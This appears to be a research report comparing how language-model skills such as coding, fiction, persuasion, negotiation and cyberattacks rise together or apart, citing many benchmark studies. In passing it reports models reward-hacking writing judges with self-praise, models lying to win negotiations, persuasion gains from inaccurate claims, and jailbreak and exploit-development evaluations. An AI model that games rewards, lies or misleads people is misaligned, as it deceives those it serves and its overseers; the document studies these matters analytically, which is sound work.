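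The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from a self-publishing website. Li, Zhu and colleagues make no claim about quality, because no readers rated the results. They cite West and Potts (2025), who found that base models did better than their post-trained versions at tasks that reward unpredictability, including creative writing. That finding conflicts with the 97% win rate, and the choice of judge may partly explain why. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) cites earlier research showing that model judges of creative writing can be biased and that human raters often disagree.

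Studies of other models confirm the loss of variety but not its timing. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), the variety of OLMo-2-7B's answers fell significantly at every stage, including RLVR. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The tuned models' stories were much less varied, and in most comparisons the largest models were the least varied.

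Whether less variety means less skill depends on the task. When answers can be wrong, some of the lost variety is just fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by measuring variety among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing wrong programs. On IFEval, 83% remained. Stories can't be separated this way because they aren't correct or incorrect. If a model's stories become more alike, that matters little to someone who wants one good story but a lot to a publisher who wants fifty. Most benchmarks score each story separately, so they would not detect this loss, and writing scores could keep rising with coding scores while models' writing became less varied.

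### Rewards for good writing

When a checker rewards little of what makes writing good, developers can build a reward that captures more of it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B-Base on writing without SFT. Their reward model reads two responses, writes principles suited to the request, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. During RL, the algorithm picks one of the model's own responses at random as a reference, so the standard rises as the model improves. A response that beats the reference earns +1, and any other earns −1.

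Jia and colleagues chose comparisons because models learn to exploit fixed scores, a failure known as reward hacking. Models trained with ordinary reward models often end a piece with a long explanation of how well it meets the request, even when it doesn't. They report steady improvement and more resistance to reward hacking than with a conventional reward model. Comparisons can also be biased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied examples for training the reward model, favoured whichever response came first in about 60% of pairs, so the researchers kept only examples where it chose correctly in both orders.

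Another approach uses a rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot or believable characters. With a fixed rubric, the reward climbs throughout training but the writing soon stops improving. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained models on one criterion at a time and found that overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, although the score on that criterion kept rising. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight, and the k − 1 older ones share the rest:

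w_new = 1/2, w_old = 1 / (2(k − 1)).

Once the fifth criterion is added, it counts for 50% and each of the other four for 12.5%. A frozen copy of the starting model judges the stories by comparing them two at a time. This can work because recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing it.

Training started from an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, which could already answer prompts, so the gains can't come from learning to do that. On FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons. Training with a fixed rubric gave 57.5% with absolute scores and 69.6% with pairwise comparisons, so comparing stories contributed more than adding criteria gradually. Three professional annotators preferred the new model's stories 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs, whereas three independent raters with the same overall preference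 would all agree on only about 38%. This is some of the best evidence that RL can improve writing by human standards.

The model's output also stayed more varied. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, ended at 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% for the fixed rubric. High entropy doesn't guarantee different plots, since a model can tell the same story in many wordings. Karouzos and colleagues saw this in Think, whose vocabulary became more varied as its stories became more alike.

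Developers can also build a verifiable task around writing. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns writing into a game in which players vote on one another's identity, so the outcome can be checked even though the quality of the prose cannot. Judges preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's, most clearly for novelty and emotion.

These methods let writing keep pace with coding under RL, but only if developers fund work on both. Such a correlation fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where skills rise together because companies work on all of them. The rubric study's main results cover fiction and health advice but not mathematics or code, so they don't show whether getting better at fiction improves other skills. The chat runs by Yin and colleagues are better evidence for transfer in that direction.

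### Games and negotiation

Negotiation can be a verifiable task, unlike most conversation. If each side has private values for the items being negotiated, a program can add up the value of what each side obtained and use that total as its reward. The model can train through self-play, against copies of itself, so nobody has to write example answers.

*SPIRAL* (2025) applies self-play to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and reports that it improves reasoning. Predicting negotiation from a coding score requires transfer the other way, from reasoning to games, and the chat and mathematics runs showed that transfer in one direction doesn't imply transfer in the other.

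Zero-sum games also leave out a central part of bargaining, finding deals that benefit both sides. Suppose early delivery is worth $300 to a buyer and costs the seller $100. If they agree on it for an extra $200, both are $100 better off. A model that practises only zero-sum games never earns a reward for finding such a deal. Practising bargaining through self-play would reward these deals, but copies of a model share its habits, and an offer that a copy accepts might offend a person.

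There is very little evidence on whether RL on code or mathematics improves negotiation. None of the experiments on mathematics, code, conversation and fiction described so far measured it. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard come closest, but they score single replies, whereas a negotiator has to remember concessions over many turns, hide the worst deal they would accept and decide when to walk away. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could train a model on code with RL, have it and the original model bargain with the same opponents over items of known value, and compare the value each obtains.

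## Released models: how coding, writing, persuasion and negotiation compare

In January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a meeting of developers that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2, then its newest model. He was answering a question about complaints that its prose was more unwieldy and harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, released eleven months earlier. Altman said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another" (Search Engine Journal, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*).

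### What the GPT-5.2 case supports

OpenAI took different approaches to the two models. It made GPT-4.5 mainly by enlarging pre-training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) cites industry insiders who say this pre-training used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.5 as natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. For GPT-5.2, it advertised spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, and the model did improve at such work. On GDPval, a test of professional tasks, judges preferred GPT-5.2's output to a human professional's 70.9% of the time, up from 38.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. Artificial Analysis ran a separate version of the test, in which GPT-5.2 finished only slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

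In Altman's account, progress in coding did not improve the writing, which fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each skill needs its own work. He also promised that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5, and said he expects even models built for coding to write well.

His account doesn't show that RL on code damaged the model's writing. GPT-5.2 is not GPT-4.5 with extra RL, so nobody has compared one model before and after that training. The complaints could have other causes. GPT-5.2 may have started from a smaller pre-trained model that never wrote as well, or OpenAI may have collected fewer human preferences about style or chosen a terse style for office work that other users disliked.

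The size of the gap is also unclear, since the evidence is mostly users' impressions. Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* cites a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who found GPT-5.2's tone flatter and its translations worse. But he also complained that it forgot details in long documents and misread cross-references, which are failures of reading rather than style.

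### Writing after GPT-5.2

Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, asks skilled writers to compare models' answers to creative, business and everyday writing tasks. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* turns their choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

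GPT-5.4 scored 1022 and GPT-5.2 scored 990, which means GPT-5.4 would be expected to win about 55% of comparisons between them. Their 95% intervals overlap, and the "Chat" version of GPT-5.2 scored 1029, slightly above GPT-5.4. There is some sign of improvement, but it depends on which version of GPT-5.2 is used for comparison. These ratings compare GPT-5.4 with other models of its time, so they don't test Altman's promise to beat GPT-4.5.

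Another evaluation of the same models produced a very different ranking. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, includes scores out of 10 for frontier models on tasks such as biographies, book reviews and fan fiction.

| Model | Hemingway-bench (Elo) | POLARIS (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1093 | 9.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1088 | 9.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1064 | 9.32 |
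| GPT-5.4 | 1022 | 9.46 |

Surge AI's writers ranked GPT-5.4 last of the four models, but it came first in POLARIS. The POLARIS paper calls its headline results a GPT-5.4 evaluation, so the model may have been judging its own stories. The POLARIS scores are also close together near the top of the scale. I put more weight on the human comparisons, although Surge AI chose the tasks and the judges and sells services to the companies whose models it ranks.

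OpenAI's later models did well on a narrower test, *CSWBench* (2026), in which models write stories whose characters switch between languages. Of twelve models, GPT-5.5 scored highest on the shorter stories and GPT-5.6 Sol on the longer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges, but OpenAI's models still ranked highest when the researchers excluded judges from the same family as the model that wrote the story.

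Training aimed at fiction can still improve writing more than general progress does, at least by its developers' own measures. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a model trained for creative writing that outscored GPT-5.5 on all seven of the project's first-chapter tests and had the best score of any model on four. The same paper calls language models inadequate judges of creative writing, so its own scores warrant some caution. In POLARIS, targeted training raised the score of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters from 6.84 to 7.90, close to the 8.11 of a Qwen model three times its size.

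### Where coding and writing rankings diverge

In June 2026, AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) relayed Anthropic's figures for SWE-bench Pro, which tests work on real software projects.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest of these four at coding but led Hemingway-bench. According to TraeAI's *The top 5 labs in Text Arena rankings by category*, it also led creative writing on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, while GPT-5.5 was especially strong in mathematics and expert tasks. Anthropic published the coding scores for both its own and its rivals' models, and developers often run such tests with different tools and settings, so small gaps mean little. Those differences are less likely to explain the 26-point gap between first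 and last.

Anthropic's models have done well at both coding and creative writing. Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to the June coding leader, ranked first for creative writing on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

| Model | Creative writing rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1525 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1521 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1518 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1518 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1504 |

An Anthropic model also placed sixth, at 1501. By the Elo formula, the leader would win only about 53% of comparisons with the sixth-place model, so the order within this group matters much less than the fact that none of the six comes from OpenAI.

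OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has reached the top of several technical tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The second score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the standard harness it uses to compare developers, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing a long context. On writing, OpenAI claims Astra produces well-structured documents in the user's style, which is closer to the office work of GPT-5.2 than to fiction. Astra isn't in Arena's top six, but it could still be a good writer, since a model a few points lower would be almost as good.

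Profiles can also change quickly. The "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found in late 2025 reflected Claude's strength at agentic work and its weaker results in advanced mathematics. By June 2026, AI Updates listed Anthropic's Fable 5 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 78.0%. Anthropic had overcome the weakness in mathematics within months while staying ahead in coding.

The leading models can differ in these ways even if skills correlate strongly across a wider range of models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares three writing tests with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.87 for Arena's creative writing ratings but only 0.47 for Mazur Creative Writing scores. In the Mazur test, a model writes a short story that must include set characters, objects and motivations, and several language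 models grade it.

By the earlier formula for scatter around a regression line, the typical error in predicting writing from MMLU-Pro is 0.49 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.87, about half the error of guessing the average for every model. At a correlation of 0.47 the error is 0.88, only slightly better than guessing the average. The usual benchmark tables leave out writing, and these results suggest that adding it could strengthen or weaken the general factor, depending on the writing test used.

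### Persuasion, model size and targeted training

Experiments on persuasion are better than those on fiction, because researchers can measure whether people change their minds. In three experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to move each participant towards an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement on a scale of 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference between their ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

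Each tenfold increase in training compute raised persuasion by 1.59 points across all the models, and by 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned for conversation in the same way. Persuasion therefore rises with scale when later training is the same, much as coding and writing do.

Among models post-trained by their developers, persuasion increased by only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The developers used different, undisclosed methods, which could hide the effect of scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the clearest example. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were thought to be the same size. In a direct comparison, the difference was 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain 3.5 points from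 scale.

GPT-4.5, whose prose users missed, was 1.25 points less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o. It had about 5.5 times the estimated compute, so the trend line for scale predicts that it would be 1.2 points more persuasive. Writing prose that people enjoy and changing their minds are evidently different skills, even within one company's models.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models directly for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points for open models, while SFT on 9,000 successful conversations added almost nothing. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o, which had roughly 50 times its training compute. For models that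 large companies had already post-trained, the average gain was only 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies varied too little for the choice to matter much.

This method doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't RL as this report uses the term, but RL could use the same reward model. The result shows that a modest effort on one skill can make up for a model's smaller size, so a small model's general score is a poor guide to how persuasive someone could make it.

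Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. A plain request to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised it to 10.6. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain request. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to give information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

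### Persuasion against expert humans

By 2026 frontier models were more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 participants with either an AI model or a human persuader. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. On political issues, the models moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

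The researchers then gave debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters made 54% more checkable claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points and they only tied with the coached debaters. Their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped as well.

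These results explain why persuasion might partly follow general capability. A model needs broad knowledge to produce 37 relevant claims, and it gains both that knowledge and fluent prose from pre-training. Beyond that, its persuasiveness depends heavily on whether its training and instructions make it use them at length. An evaluator could use a coding score to judge that a new model probably has the knowledge and fluency, but not to judge which of two leading models is more persuasive.

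Persuasion itself may be more than one skill. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so when they tested behaviour, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a different strategy, which was to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The model raised donations by 21.3 pence over a control conversation, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Opus 4.6 had also been the best model in the political studies, so in this case the same model was good at both kinds of persuasion.

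Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation study, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who typed to strangers, so the results are little evidence of how a model would do against an experienced salesperson or in a voice conversation.

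### Negotiation between released models

Results from older models gave some reason to expect general ability to carry over to bargaining. In the buying and selling game in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), GPT-4o-era models that scored higher on knowledge, coding and math benchmarks generally won more often and got better prices, though with exceptions.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, shows that results depend a lot on the kind of negotiation. It had 13 models bargain with one another in cases adapted from business school courses. Each side has a private payoff and an outside option, the value it gets if talks fail. The "pie" is the total gain over both outside options, and a model's score depends on the share it captures. In one case, a homeowner and a contractor negotiate only the price. Two others involve several issues, such as the salary,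 bonus, start date and location in a job offer, and a good trade can make the pie bigger.

The researchers estimate a skill θ for each model. Leaving aside the advantages of role and of speaking first, model i should capture a share of

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

from model j. In price bargaining, GPT-5 came first with 0.46 and Claude Opus 4.5 came eleventh with −0.32, so GPT-5 should take about 69% of the pie when they meet. Where there were several issues, Opus 4.5 came first and GPT-5 fourth, and Opus 4.5 should take about 54%. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of bargaining works out at only 0.33. With so few models, that is indistinguishable from zero.

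If scores on two kinds of negotiation predict each other this poorly, a coding score can hardly predict "negotiation" well. The models were all fairly capable, which lowers the correlation, and many of the differences in rank are within the margin of error. But the reversal between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in price bargaining is larger than that margin.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded how often each model calculated correctly.

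| Model | Correct calculations | Rank, price only | Rank, several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 1 | 4 |
| Grok-4 | 93.5% | 5 | 6 |
| Grok-3 | 15.3% | 9 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 4 | 10 |

The three accurate models, all heavily trained in reasoning, did better than the other three at haggling over price, with an average rank of 3 against 6.3. In deals with several issues, which require more calculation, both groups had an average rank of 6. Large gains in arithmetic, the sort of skill that RLVR trains directly, evidently didn't lead to larger shares in those deals.

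Reasoning may help more with increasing a deal's total value for both sides. When two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 achieved 94–96% of the maximum total value, compared with 87% for pairs of trained business students and 81% for GPT-4.1. But o4-mini, a reasoning model, achieved only 78%, and Opus 4.5, the best at capturing a share of the value in such deals, achieved 80%.

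Willingness to lie also affects the scores. Models judged to lie more than their opponents won a slightly larger share of the value being negotiated, and several lied far more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying rose from 23% to 50%. Training that made a model more honest could therefore lower its negotiation score without making it less able to negotiate.

GPT-5 won 60% of the value at stake when it negotiated a property sale against trained students. In a job negotiation, the students won 54%, a lead that could be due to chance, even though the researchers had given GPT-5 extra software for tracking preferences and planning.

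### Reasoning on, reasoning off, and RL on bargaining

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They had models buy products from a language model acting as the seller. A completed purchase at price P earns

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost, neither of which the other side knows. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. Five of the models took the test with reasoning both off and on.

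| Model | Reward, off | Reward, on | Deals, off | Deals, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.354 | 0.402 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.261 | 0.324 | 85.9% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.286 | 0.234 | 78.1% | 77.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.063 | 0.117 | 58.4% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.218 | −0.007 | 52.9% | 66.8% |

Reasoning improved four of the five models, mostly by helping them reach a deal and stay within budget. It barely changed the price they got. When GPT-5.4 made a deal, it captured 43% of the available gain without reasoning and 44% with it. As in the earlier comparison on Raven's matrices, switching reasoning off doesn't undo any changes RL made to the weights.

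RL on bargaining had a far larger effect. Liu and colleagues trained a later version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 802 products, using R as the reward. The model's average reward on unseen products rose from 0.013 to 0.766, almost twice that of GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Scale helped much less, since going from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters among Qwen3 models from the same series without this training raised the reward only from −0.113 to 0.112.

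With a budget of $56 for a $70 beauty product, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon agreed to pay the full $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and bought at $30. Partway through training, the model's opening offers had become so low that sellers often walked away, but it then learned to make concessions. The trained model also did better than the other models when the seller was GPT-5.4, which it had not trained against, although its reward fell to 0.408.

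Liu and colleagues rewarded and tested the trained model only as a buyer haggling over price, so it is a specialist at least in that sense. They did not test whether its coding or writing changed, or whether it could negotiate a job offer. The two kinds of bargaining were weakly correlated in PieArena, which is a reason not to assume that it could.

Negotiation results also depend on the set-up. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce an earlier benchmark, where the choice of models and the software around them made it harder to compare results with other studies. The time limit in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) could penalise models for reasoning at length, because a model that repeatedly takes more than 90 seconds to reply forfeits that day's bargaining.

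### Why released models are weak evidence on cause

OpenAI attributes Astra's results to investment in pre-training, RL and alignment together. It doesn't publish how much each contributed or what the training data contained, and its competitors disclose similarly little. Between releases, a company may change the pre-trained model, the RL tasks, the preferences behind its reward models and the default length of answers. If coding improves and writing doesn't, any of these changes could be responsible.

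The two versions of GPT-4o come closest to a controlled comparison, because they were probably the same scale. They show that later training can change persuasiveness by 3.5 points. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so the gain could have come from RL, SFT or a tendency to give more facts.

Companies also test their models before release and can fix a skill that has gotten worse, so released models may show weaker trade-offs than training produced. Altman's remarks are informative partly because he explained the priorities behind a weakness that remained at release. To find out whether RL on code harmed GPT-5.2's prose, OpenAI could ask readers to compare stories from the model just before and after that stage of training, with the same instructions and length limit.

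## Dangerous capability tests: how closely they follow general scores

Developers and governments also test whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. They can use general scores to choose which models to test first only if these dangerous skills rise with general ability. Hazardous knowledge has risen closely with general scores, but skill at cyberattacks and practical help in a laboratory are harder to predict from them.

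### Hazardous knowledge and the general component

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined which safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They ran a principal component analysis on models' scores from 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. Each model's capability score is its position on the first component, which explained 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models. For each safety benchmark, they then computed the rank correlation between the models' results and their capability scores.

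The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The study scored it as a safety test, with higher scores for models that knew less, so all the published correlations with general ability are negative. Reversing the sign gives the correlation between hazardous knowledge and general ability among the chat models.

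| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The 12 ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Suppose a thirteenth benchmark correlated at that level with each of them. Its correlation with their first component would be

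r√K / √(1 + (K − 1)r) = 0.675 × √12 / √8.425 ≈ 0.81.

Scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests therefore correlated with the component at least as strongly as scores on another ordinary benchmark would. For these models, a WMDP score gave almost the same information as a general score.

General capability scores predicted what a model knew much better than whether it would resist misuse. Ren and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model that would normally refuse. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated with capability at between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

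The high correlations come from a sample that ranged from a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B. Today's leading models are much closer in capability. If the standard deviation of their capability scores were 0.3 times that of the sample, the earlier formula for range restriction would reduce a correlation of 0.875 to about 0.48. The study also predates reasoning models, so it can't show whether RL on mathematics and code has weakened the correlation.

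### Cyber time horizons and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, which is harder than answering questions about security. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes with an 80% success rate. Human experts timed over a third of the tasks, and AISI used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

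In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then far exceeded both trends. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations.

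How far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trends is uncertain because the test was too easy for them. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with older models. The earlier trend is more certain, since the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

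AISI also runs "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In AISI's first evaluation in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 then finished it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI now gave GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as three of ten.

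Ten attempts per model are too few to separate the two models on this range. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the split would be six to three or more uneven 37% of the time. The ranges are also easier than many real targets because their networks are small and have no active defences, and the model starts with access to the network.

### Whether general ability jumped too

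Epoch AI's general index shows no comparable break. Its best score rose from 150 to 167 between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the index's usual pace.

Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks to allow a comparison in similar units. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. If general ability stayed on trend, predicting Mythos Preview's cyber skill from its general score would have underestimated it by roughly half a year of progress.

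But general ability may have jumped too. The two ECI scores come from before and after Mythos Preview, so they don't show that model's general ability in April. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, progress sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, depending on where the analyst places the break. That estimate is imprecise because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well, but it still weakens the case that cyber skill rose faster than other skills.

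The design of the tests can also turn steady progress into a sudden jump. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each with probability q, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is

P = q³².

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Improving by eight points on each step takes the model from almost never finishing to finishing about half the time. Real attacks allow retries, so the numbers would differ, but any test that requires many steps in a row to succeed will exaggerate a modest gain in reliability. CyScenarioBench, another test of complete attacks, shows similar extremes. Claude Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs and Mythos Preview 29.2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark finished none.

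"Cyber" also covers skills that may improve at different rates. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of that flaw. It considers the jump clear for exploits. Anthropic reached the same view from its own tests, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's ability a "step-change".

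The evidence on finding software flaws is mixed. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after companies began using Mythos Preview on their own software. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for that work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

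### Trained for hacking, or a result of better coding

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI similarly sees cyber skill across the field increasingly as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming.

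If that account is right, it is an example of transfer in frontier models, where controlled experiments are scarce. But debugging large programs involves much of what it takes to find a security flaw, so the result doesn't suggest that coding would help equally with biology or negotiation. The account also rests on Anthropic's own description, and outsiders can't check how the company separated security tasks from ordinary programming tasks.

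OpenAI's results fit the same explanation. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programmers, scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI linked its models' rising capabilities to their ability to work longer without help. Long programming tasks are therefore a more likely cause than knowledge of security.

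But a model can be good at coding without being equally good at hacking. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes the model's performance as close to that of the larger Claude Opus 4.8, including on coding and tool use, but with a "much lower ability to perform cybersecurity tasks" than the company's Opus models had at the time. The gap could come from the model's size, its training data or a decision to hold back this skill. A regulator who relied on Sonnet 5's general scores would have overestimated its cyber skill, the opposite of the error with Mythos Preview.

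Developers have also begun to release versions meant for security work. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of approved customers and reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. Google plans a version of Gemini 4 Neon for trusted defenders and claims record results on several security benchmarks, while the standard model ranks third on one general index, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Such versions would count as specialists here only if they had extra training, but they may simply refuse fewer requests.

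### Biology: from written answers to laboratory work

The main evidence on practical help in biology is a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The researchers had picked these models for their strong results on biology benchmarks.

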